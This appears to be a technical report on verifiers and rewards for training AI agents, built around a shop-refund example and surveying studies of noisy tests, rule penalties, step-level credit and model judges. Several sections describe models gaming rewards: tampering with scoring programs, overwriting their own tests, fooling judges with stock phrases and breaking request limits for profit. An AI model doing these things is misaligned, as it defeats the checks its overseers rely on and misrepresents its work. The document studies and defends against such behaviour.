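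| True success | Measured pass rate | Wrong share of passes | Correct share of fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 70% | 1% |
| 30% | 31% | 23% | 9% |
| 80% | 66% | 3% | 47% |

The verifier is equally accurate in all three rows. On hard tasks, so many attempts are wrong that the ones passed by mistake outnumber the correct ones that pass. If a developer keeps only the passing attempts at tasks like those in the first row, 70% of the attempts in the training data will be wrong.

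That is still better than no filter, which would leave 95% wrong. Filtering multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by $(1-f_-)/f_+$, which is 8 here. If the model reproduced exactly the attempts it was trained on, repeated rounds would raise its success rate from 5% to 30%, then 77%, then 96%. This requires the errors to be random. If the false passes all come from one kind of wrong attempt that passes every time, later rounds can't remove it, and the success rate never exceeds 30%.

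The developer can reduce the damage by estimating the true success rate for each task. Rearranging the formula for the pass rate gives

$$s = \frac{m - f_+}{J}.$$

When a task's pass rate is close to the false-pass rate, most of the attempts that pass are wrong. The developer can leave such tasks out, but this also removes some of the hardest tasks. Identifying them takes many attempts per task. With eight attempts and a false-pass rate of 10%, an agent that never solves the task still gets at least one pass 57% of the time, so selecting tasks that have both passes and failures would keep many impossible ones.

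### Errors the agent can trigger

A real verifier's errors are usually systematic rather than random. It gives the same wrong verdict whenever an attempt has a certain property, and an agent can learn to produce that property.

Suppose the shop's verifier skips the refund test whenever an order carries a "manual review" flag. At first the agent sets the flag in 2% of its attempts, without refunding anyone, and succeeds in 30% of the rest. The false-pass rate is under 3% and $J$ is 0.97, close to perfect. But flagged attempts always pass, while the others pass only 30% of the time, so training will teach the agent to flag every order unless it learns to handle refunds first. The false-pass rate then climbs toward 100%, and the $J$ measured at the start no longer applies.

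Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared errors in checks under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and inserted one kind of error into an otherwise perfect check.

| Error in the check | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false fails | Slower learning |
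| Correct answers in a common format fail | Slower learning |
| Correct answers written in English fail | Much slower learning |
| Answers close to the right number pass | Stalls at a lower level |
| Any answer with a certain polite opening word passes | Stalls at a lower level |
| Any answer that names a certain programming language passes | Collapses to almost zero |

The English rule rejected nearly every correct answer at the start, but training recovered. One model switched to Chinese, and the other repeated words in a way that made the language detector misidentify the language. A false fail trains the model to avoid whatever triggers it, which does not necessarily interfere with doing the task.

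The two rules that each rewarded a single word had very different effects. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with a clean check, 64.3% when the polite word was rewarded and 0.6% when the programming language's name was rewarded. The polite word came before ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic, so rewarding it did little direct harm, but once every answer passed, the model had nothing more to learn from. The programming language's name came with a different way of working, in which the model wrote code it could not run and made up the result.

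To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. They measured how common each phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it had a higher or lower true reward than average. Common phrases caused collapse if they tended to appear in worse answers and a stall if they tended to appear in better ones. Rare phrases that tended to appear in worse answers mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

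Another comparison shows that a check's error rate alone is a poor predictor of how well training goes. One check accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right number. A second accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer errors at the start. Training went worse with the second check, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

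With a perfect check at every tenth step, training was delayed rather than stalled. Preventing collapse required one at every second step, and even then the model usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct work.

Gupta and Joshi find the same division across their 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, false passes that the model can trigger cause stalls or collapse, and other systematic errors do limited or gradual damage. The harm from random errors varies, however. One model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when 40% of questions had their rewards flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. In one study with a fixed training budget, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

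The survey's distinction between random and systematic errors comes from the arithmetic experiment, in which the model gives a single answer and calls no tools. Most of the models in the other studies also give a single answer without tools, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checks used for agents, but no training studies of them. *Arctic-SWE*, which appeared after their search ended, reports better training results with strengthened tests, as Rajan notes. It is therefore reasonable to expect the division into delay, stall and collapse to hold for agents, but there is little direct evidence for it.

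### An experiment with leaky tests

In the arithmetic study, the researchers planted the errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how the gaps already in an ordinary set of tests affect training, and registered the main predictions and the analysis in advance.

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, using the original tests for reward in one arm and only the additional tests in the other. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps in each arm. Zhang then evaluated both arms on 292 problems kept out of training, using the additional tests to score every solution.

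The arm with weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On the held-out problems it was 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Zhang had decided beforehand to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the result met that standard. Both arms improved on the starting model by about 2 points, so the small difference can't be explained by training having no effect.

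Zhang then examined all 2,821 attempts that had passed the weak tests and failed the additional ones. Only 47.6% were wrong programs (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). In the rest, the additional tests were faulty, used inputs that the task didn't allow, followed a different convention from the program, or ran out of time. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang found more of these cases. Estimating a verifier's errors with a stricter set of tests can therefore overstate them, since trusting the additional tests here would have doubled the number of programs counted as wrong.

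Rewarding wrong code that passed the weak tests did little harm because the model had no single trick to repeat, and an error that passes on one problem doesn't help on the next. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so only wrong programs received a positive advantage. But false passes made up about 15% of rewarded attempts early in training and about the same share at the end, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. On the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 truly wrong programs were different.

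The errors were present before training, so a developer could have predicted where they would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the weak tests, measured the share that failed the additional tests. The ranking of problems by this share closely matched their ranking by false passes during training (a correlation of 0.80). On the 77 problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would have removed about half of all false passes.

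Two other small models gave similar results. The share of truly wrong programs was 45.4% for one and 62.8% for the other, although Zhang reviewed the second less thoroughly. In a follow-up, both models also trained for 800 steps, and the share of false passes again did not grow. The test was sensitive enough to make this convincing for one model, but it could easily have missed a slow increase for the other.

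The experiment covered only models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, short problems, and attempts that each consisted of a single program. With five runs per arm, it could have missed a true loss of up to 1.5 points. Training with weak tests may have done some local damage, since the first model then did 1.6 points worse on held-out problems with leaky tests. But Zhang ran that comparison after seeing the data, and one of the other models showed the opposite. The result supports using imperfect tests for a short run with a small model, but it doesn't show that a capable agent would not exploit gaps in the tests if given thousands of attempts.

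### When training finds the flaw

In other experiments the model did find the flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe several, involving three kinds of exploit.

| Kind of exploit | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Empty or generic text that a judge model accepts | With one judge, 94% of outputs became the same stock phrase; with another, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers |
| Satisfying a narrow check without the intended reasoning | The reward kept rising after about step 250 while true performance stalled |
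| Altering the program that does the scoring | One model cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems |

In each case, one behavior earns the reward on many tasks. This is probably the main difference from Zhang's experiment, where each wrong program fitted a single problem. Agents are more exposed to errors that reward the same behavior across tasks, because hundreds of their tasks may share the same tools, database and checking code. For example, a flaw in the shop's `refund_order` check would affect every refund task.

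Even a flaw that can be exploited on every task affects training only if the model finds it. In one experiment, models could overwrite their own tests, but only two of eight learned to do so through rewards alone. Six models first imitated a stronger model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Removing the cheating solutions from the imitation data prevented this. In another experiment, a model tried to alter the scoring program and failed, stopped trying for a while, then tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce, which is an argument against training on tasks that are far too hard.

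The effects may extend beyond the flawed tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learns to cheat in training can misbehave more broadly, as both Rajan and Zhang note. Zhang adds that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment read as honest attempts, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary false passes carry the same risk. Zhang also cites a 2026 experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which the cheating rate fell to 3% under correct rewards but the ability to cheat remained. If that holds more widely, fixing a check partway through training could hide the problem without removing it.

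Developers have few reliable defenses. If they know the error rates, they can correct the updates mathematically, but Gupta and Joshi found no test of this against errors the model can trigger. Adversarial hardening removes some flaws in advance. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested any defense against exploitable false passes during training, each on one task or a few models.

A developer can always keep scoring a sample of the agent's current attempts with a stricter method. This is useful because a check that was accurate on the starting model's attempts may be much less accurate on a later version's. A gap between the training reward and the stricter score is not alarming in itself, since Zhang's models had a gap of more than 8 points and little harm resulted. Training should stop when the reward keeps rising but the stricter score starts to fall.

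## Checking the path as well as the outcome

Even a perfect test of the final database would pass rollout C, in which the agent refunds the right card without reading the refund policy. The verifier must check the history of the agent's actions to detect the skipped step. Developers can use that history in several ways, which differ mainly in the resources they require and the errors they miss.

| Method | What it reads | Cost | What it misses |
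|---|---|---|---|
| Executable rule | Tool calls and states, in order | An engineer's time to write it, then almost nothing per rollout | Anything that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Credit for single steps | The error message, if any, from each call | Almost nothing, because the tools already return it | Wrong calls that run without error |
| Judge for each action | The conversation up to that action | At least one model call per action | Mistakes that only later steps reveal |
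| Model that scores whole rollouts | The complete record | At least one model call on a very long text, often after training the model | Which step was at fault |

### When breaking a rule pays

An executable rule is a short program. The shop's rule could go through the tool calls in order and report a violation if a `refund_order` call has no `get_refund_policy` call before it.

Leaving such a rule out of the reward is risky if breaking it helps the agent succeed. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built more than 800 tasks to study this. In the central tasks, the agent can finish the job within the stated rules, but some rule-breaking attempt earns more reward than any compliant attempt can. To verify both conditions, Shen ran one compliant and one rule-breaking attempt through the agent's own tools and calculated the highest reward a compliant attempt could earn, or an upper limit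 on it.

In one group of tasks, the agent has to complete jobs using local computation and requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software accepts more, and extra requests let the agent complete more jobs. The reward accurately measures the work done, but it doesn't account for whether the agent stayed within the request limit.

Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on task reward alone. In one run, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, and the rest were ordinary tasks that gave the agent enough permission to do all the work. After 128 updates, the agent broke the request limit for profit in 47 of 48 test attempts (97.9%). Mixing in ordinary tasks delayed the rule-breaking but didn't prevent it. When compared earlier in training, after equal amounts of it, an agent trained on the same mixture broke the limit in 18.8%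 of attempts, and one trained only on tasks that rewarded rule-breaking did so in 81.3%.

On test tasks where the extra requests were allowed, the agent with the 97.9% rate did all the available work, while the starting model did 83% of it, so a developer who measured only the work done would have seen only improvement. Training also did more than strengthen an existing tendency. On nine tasks where the starting model never broke the limit in 36 attempts, a trained model broke it in 32.

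Other tasks asked the agent to repair software and publish a report on the result, and the reward depended on the report. The trained agent broke the rules in all 48 attempts, usually raising its score while doing less real repair. A better outcome check could catch this ordinary kind of false pass, but not violations of the request limit, because in that case the agent really did the work.

### How large the penalty has to be

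Shen's remedy subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any rollout that breaks a rule:

$$R(x) = R_{\text{task}}(x) - \lambda I(x),$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if the history contains a violation and 0 otherwise. Let $V_c$ be the highest task reward that a compliant attempt can earn and $V_s$ the highest that a rule-breaking attempt can earn. The penalty leaves $V_c$ unchanged and lowers the other to $V_s - \lambda$. Compliance therefore pays better exactly when

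$$V_c > V_s - \lambda, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda > V_s - V_c.$$

Suppose the shop's agents must get an explicit yes from the customer before cancelling an order, and some customers leave the conversation before answering. Agents that wait for the yes earn an average reward of 0.6, while agents that cancel at once earn 0.9 before any penalty. The penalty for cancelling without a yes must therefore exceed 0.3. With a penalty of 0.2, cancelling at once would still earn 0.7, and training would favor it.

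The same condition follows from the average advantage. If a share $q$ of rollouts break the rule and pass with probability $p_1$, and the others pass with probability $p_0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{violation}] = (1-q)(p_1 - p_0 - \lambda).$$

With $q = 0.25$ and the pass rates above, a penalty of 0.2 gives rule-breaking an average advantage of +0.075, and a penalty of 0.5 gives it −0.15. If breaking the rule doesn't change the pass rate, as with C's lookup on ordinary orders, any positive penalty discourages it on average.

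Developers seldom know the gap in advance, but when rewards run from 0 to 1 it cannot exceed 1, so a penalty above 1 is always enough. Shen set $\lambda$ to 1. With a large penalty, a false alarm from a faulty rule lowers the agent's reward as much as failing the task. If the penalty applies only once per rollout, an agent that has broken one rule loses no further reward for breaking a second.

The next table shows the effect on the request-limit tasks when Shen applied the penalty from the start of training. "Safe completion" means the agent met the task's minimum goal without any violation.

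| Measure | Starting model | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Safe completion | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done when extra requests are allowed | 83.4% | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The penalty only slightly reduced the agent's useful work. It made fewer requests when it had a limit and used the extra requests when it had permission, so the agent had not simply learned to avoid the outside service.

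Shen then tested the agents on 32 new tasks of a kind that neither had trained on. In these tasks, the agent prepares work for release, but the owner changes the approval rules partway through, so an earlier approval no longer counts. Safe completion was 67.2% for the starting model, 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone, and 89.1% for the one trained with the penalty. Training on task reward alone therefore lowered safe completion by about 14 points, while training with the penalty raised it by about 22. Both trained agents did all the work in every attempt, so an outcome check would have given them the same score. On harder tasks in which permission to use a service was also withdrawn and reissued, the penalty raised safe completion only from 45.3% to 56.3%.

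Adding the penalty after the agent had learned to break the rules worked much less well. On the request-limit tasks, 44 of 48 attempts contained a violation when training continued on task reward, and 34 did when it continued with the penalty. Only 4 of 48 did in the runs that used the penalty from the start. The two experiments used different tasks and lengths of training, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers should write the rules before training begins. All of Shen's main results come from one small model, with one trained version per condition, so another training run could give different figures.

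### The four rollouts with penalties

Suppose the shop deducts 0.2 for B's wrong lookup and 0.5 for C's skipped step.

| Rollout | Outcome | Penalty | Reward | Advantage before | Advantage now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.33 | +0.57 |
| B, opens the wrong order first | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| C, skips the policy lookup | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.33 | −0.10 |
| D, refunds to store credit | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

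Training now discourages C although it passed. C's advantage is $0.5 - (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = -0.10$. The other three rollouts average 0.6, so C's penalty had to exceed 0.4 to make its advantage negative. If B had kept its full reward, a penalty just over 0.33 would have been enough. Penalizing B's harmless error therefore makes C's serious error slightly harder to discourage.

The penalties would have ranked A above C even if all four rollouts had passed, when outcome rewards alone give no signal.

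C's −0.10 still applies to the whole rollout, including its correct order lookup and cancellation. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) instead attaches the penalty to the tokens of the offending action. Its rule program examines each action and the state before it, deducting points for a forbidden action and giving credit when the agent meets an outstanding requirement. In C, only the refund call made without a policy lookup would lose points, and in A the policy lookup would gain some.

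Li and Shi tested this on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, with penalties for destructive commands such as deleting whole folders. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66, averaged over five training runs. The agent also took about three times as many useful actions, so it had not become passive. Success was about the same, 9.7% against 12.2%, but the agent failed about nine tasks in ten, so this result doesn't show whether the penalty would reduce success on tasks it can do. On easier simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, nearly all attempts became free of violations and success stayed high.

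Penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing, because an agent that takes no actions breaks no rules. When Li and Shi trained on a penalty without an outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run. The same pressure can arise in ordinary training on hard tasks, because when every rollout fails, the penalty provides the only signal. Li and Shi recommend keeping the outcome as the main reward and penalizing specific actions, never a lack of progress. They also gave the agent a few examples of compliant attempts early on, since it can't learn to prefer behavior it never tries. For the shop, this means writing the rule as "no refund without an earlier policy lookup" rather than "every rollout must contain a policy lookup", because an agent that correctly declines a refund would break the second version.

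### Whether to penalize B at all

The shop has no rule against opening a customer's other orders. A program could flag every lookup of an order the customer did not mention, but it would also flag useful lookups, such as checking whether she had placed the same order twice.

There is some evidence that wasted steps do harm even when they change nothing, because they stay in the text the agent reads before each later action. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused attempts partway through in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and inserted extra turns into the history without changing the state of the house or the number of actions left. One failed action with its error message lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 to 2.3 points for a neutral turn of the same length.

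B's lookup ran without error, so it resembles the neutral turn more than the failed one. If it lowers the shop agent's expected reward about as much as the neutral turn does, the loss is 0.01 to 0.02 out of a reward of 1, at most about a tenth of the 0.2 penalty. The outcome reward already accounts for that loss on average, because rollouts with wasted steps fail slightly more often. A penalty of 0.2 is therefore too high, and it may be best to have none, unless the lookup is itself expensive or forbidden, such as opening a stranger's order.

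Rejected calls are a better target for a small penalty. Wang, An and colleagues trained agents on two advantages, one for succeeding at the task and one for the share of calls that ran. They normalized the two separately before combining them, which keeps the more variable one from dominating. In all six combinations of model and environment, success was 3.3 to 10.0 points higher than with outcome rewards alone. Adding the same share directly to the reward helped less. The method still gives one advantage to a whole rollout, and an agent could raise its share by making easy calls it doesn't need. B would get full marks for its calls, since both lookups ran.

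### Credit for single steps

The tools' error messages can also adjust the advantage of each step separately. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents*, call their version of this GVPO. It starts from the rollout's outcome advantage $\hat{A}$, its reward minus the group's average, and changes it only at steps where the agent's code failed to run. A summary, Papernotes' *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents*, gives the rule:

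| Result of the step | Outcome advantage of the rollout | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Ran | Any | $\hat{A}$ |
| Failed | Positive | 0 |
| Failed | Zero | −0.2 |
| Failed | Negative | $1.2\,\hat{A}$ |

Suppose the shop's agent calls `refund_order` without a destination, reads the error and tries again. If the rollout ends with an above-average reward, the failed call gets an advantage of zero, so training neither reinforces nor punishes the corrected mistake. In a below-average rollout, the failed call is penalized 20% more than the other steps. When every rollout in the group passes, the failed call gets an advantage of −0.2 and all other steps get zero, so the agent still learns to avoid recoverable errors on easy tasks.

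Dai and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model in AppWorld. According to Papernotes, they started from the same model as Chen and colleagues and, like them, trained on 72 tasks. The agent completed 72.6% of the ordinary test tasks and 49.4% of the harder ones, compared with 71.3% and 45.7% for LOOP, the earlier outcome-only method. On the harder tasks, the agent beat OpenAI's o1 by 12.7 points. It spent nearly half its steps consulting the documentation before acting, and its code failed less often than the code of agents trained by the other methods.

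It is hard to tell how much of this came from the step signal, because GVPO also allows larger increases than decreases in a token's probability. Going back to equal limits lowered the two scores to 60.1% and 40.5%. Doubling the penalty from 0.2 to 0.4 made training unstable. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards alone can be enough for long interactive tasks, including those in AppWorld, and gives the agent a larger context and more turns.

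The more important limit for the shop is that GVPO would not change the advantages in B or C, because opening order 1024 and refunding without the policy both run without error.

### A judge for every action

A judge can examine actions that no error message or rule covers. The difficulty is that an action may look wrong only in hindsight. When the agent opens order 1024, it may have good reason to think that this is the order the customer means. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, therefore train a judge to decide whether each action was valid given only what the agent knew at that moment. Their method has three stages:

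1. Collect attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model attempts each of τ-bench's 500 retail training tasks five times.

2. Train the judge. A team of larger models labels every action in those attempts. They look for three faults: relying on made-up information, breaking a rule of the shop, and using the wrong tool. The labeling models may see hidden information, such as the reference solution. The judge learns to predict their labels and explanations without that information.

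3. Train the agent. The first model attempts the tasks again, and the judge now reviews each action before it takes effect. If the judge rejects an action, the model reads the explanation and revises it. A smaller agent then learns to imitate the attempts that earned full reward.

The third stage improves on ordinary filtering, which keeps C even though the agent skipped the policy lookup. If the judge works correctly, it stops the agent before the refund. The agent then reads the policy, and the attempt added to the training data includes the lookup.

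On τ-bench's retail test, CAST mainly improved consistency. With ordinary filtering, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 27.6% of single attempts and solved 12.2% of tasks in all four attempts. With CAST, it succeeded in 26.1% of single attempts and solved 16.5% of tasks in all four. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, the single-attempt rate rose from 27.6% to 30.0% and the four-attempt rate from 12.2% to 14.8%. These are differences of only a few tasks. The training also carried over poorly to the airline tasks, which have different rules. The smaller agent's success rate there fell from 32.5% before training to 13.5% after filtering and 19.0% after CAST.

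GPT-4.1, used as a judge with instructions but no special training, flagged about two-thirds of the correct actions as faulty. The trained judges flagged fewer: 18% for the one with 4 billion parameters and 15% for the one with 8 billion. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the 32-billion-parameter model's actions, the model's average success fell from 31.7% to 22.8% because the model kept revising correct actions. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, success in single attempts was about the same as without a judge, at 30.4%, but success in all four attempts rose from 11.5% to 19.5%.

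Saeidi and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to help select attempts for imitation, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. An agent trained with those rewards could more easily learn to satisfy the judge. The judge also requires substantial computation, with a call for every action and more for every revision, on top of the models that label its training data.

### Scoring whole rollouts without running tests

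A model can also read a complete rollout and give it one score. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, do this for agents that fix software issues. Their scorer reads the entire record and predicts a single token, YES if the agent resolved the issue or NO if it did not. With $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$ as the log-probabilities of the two tokens, the score is

$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y} + e^{\ell_N}}.$$

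Because $s$ can take any value from 0 to 1, it distinguishes between rollouts that the tests score alike. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the quality of the debugging can differ greatly even when all attempts at an issue pass or all fail. Shum and colleagues combine the score with the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{tests pass} \\ s & \text{tests fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{unfinished} \end{cases}$$

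A rollout that fails the tests never gets a higher reward than one that passes, so the scorer can only change the ranking among passing rollouts and among failing ones.

A 30-billion-parameter agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with the combined reward, and 51.8% when trained with tests alone. With the scorer alone, the agent improved faster at first because it received a detailed signal from the beginning, but it finished below the agent trained with the combined reward. Shum and colleagues attribute the worse final result to errors in the scores. On rollouts from the Qwen3-Coder models, the scorer ranked a successful rollout above a failed one only about 77% of the time.

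A poor scorer can seriously harm training. Two early scorers were almost equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, adding 4.7 and 4.5 points to the success rate. Used as rewards, the first produced steady improvement and the second made training collapse. The second was worse at separating successes from failures overall, and its scores poorly reflected the probability of success. Choosing the best attempt only requires the top score to be right, whereas training uses all the scores. On Terminal-Bench, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated scorer succeeded in 15.0% of tasks, compared with 30.0% for one trained with tests.

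The scorer doesn't need tests to score a rollout, but Shum and colleagues used test results to label its training data. It therefore learned to predict whether the tests would pass, and it may have learned to miss some of the same errors. A scorer trained this way for the shop would be unlikely to mark C down, since skipping the lookup rarely changes the result. Rollout records are also very long, so the scorer could score only 12.5% of them with a 32,000-token context window and needed 128,000 tokens to score nearly all of them.

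Instead of training a scorer, developers can ask a general model to grade rollouts. Ordinary model judges give many rollouts the same grade, and Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. They average 20 possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This removes most ties and raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4%. With the best combination of criteria, the method still ranked more than one in five pairs incorrectly.

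### Why verdicts on the path are less certain

People agree less about how well an agent worked than about whether it succeeded. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had two people independently judge each of 106 attempts at website tasks. They disagreed about the outcome in 22 cases and about the process in 29. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.57 for the outcome and 0.45 for the process. The process kappa fell to 0.36 when the researchers derived the verdict from detailed scores.

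The gap is modest for a sample of this size, but it remained after the reviewers saw an AI judge's verdicts and reasons. They still disagreed about the process in 28 cases. Human opinion on the process is therefore a less certain standard for training or tuning a judge. Rosset and colleagues' judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.58 for the outcome and 0.43 for the process.

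That judge made 65 model calls for one attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria. At that rate, one training step with 1,024 rollouts would take more than 66,000 calls.

Judges can also penalize agents for requirements that nobody set. Rosset and colleagues found that models often invent criteria when they write a scoring guide. For a request to find a concert and some songs by the performers, one guide also included criteria for ticket information and web links. The researchers got better results when one model call wrote the guide without access to the attempt and a second call applied it. When a single call did both, the criteria tended to fit what the agent had done.

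A careful-looking process can also mislead people. One reviewer first approved an agent's search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions because the agent had set all the right filters, even though it then picked a car that was not the cheapest on the page. Reviewers changed 34 verdicts on the outcome after reading the judge's reasons, 31 of them from success to failure. If people give credit for looking methodical, a judge may do so too, and an agent in training could learn to look methodical without doing better work. Models in training have already exploited cruder weaknesses in judges, such as accepting a stock phrase as an answer.

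An agent can't pass a fixed rule by persuasion, but fixed rules reject valid alternatives that their writers did not foresee. If the shop later put the refund policy in the result of `get_order`, the rule would penalize an agent that read it there and therefore didn't call `get_refund_policy`. A rule should test whether the agent got the information, regardless of how. Here, it should accept any earlier tool result that contains the policy. A blanket rule against invalid calls would be even worse, since it would have rejected nearly all the successful attempts in one of Rezaeian and colleagues' settings.

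### Which check to use first

Developers should write an executable rule wherever they can. A rule takes almost no compute to run, and anyone who doubts a verdict can inspect the action that caused it. Shen also argues against relying on a judge's unexplained verdict, because it may not show which action broke which requirement. A judge is worth the extra compute for errors that depend on meaning, such as a false promise to a customer.

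| Error at the shop | First check to try |
|---|---|
| Refunds without knowing the policy (rollout C) | Rule: an earlier tool result must contain the policy |
| Changes the address, then restores it | Rule: report every change outside the task, even if the agent later reverses it |
| Reads a stranger's order | Rule: the order must belong to the current customer |
| Promises the refund today when the policy allows five days | Judge: compare the message with the policy |
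| Opens the customer's other order first (rollout B) | None: leave it to the outcome reward |

Rule-based checks and a judge's scores should not carry the same weight. The penalty for breaking a reliable rule can be large enough to outweigh success, and for a privacy breach it should be. A judge's deductions should be small enough that a passing rollout still scores above a failing one, as in SWE-RM's combined reward, so that the judge's mistakes can't override the outcome check. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also recommends combining tests with other checks for coding agents, and rebuilding the combination as the agents improve.

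People should then read a random sample of rollouts that the rules and the judge flagged, and another of rollouts that both cleared. The first sample shows how often the checks penalize good work, and the second can reveal errors that nobody thought to check for. If reviewers read 100 cleared rollouts and find no violation, the share of cleared rollouts with violations is probably below 3%, since a 3% share would produce at least one violation in the sample about 95% of the time. If they find a violation, the developer can often turn it into a new rule. As with outcome checks, reviewers need fresh samples as training continues.
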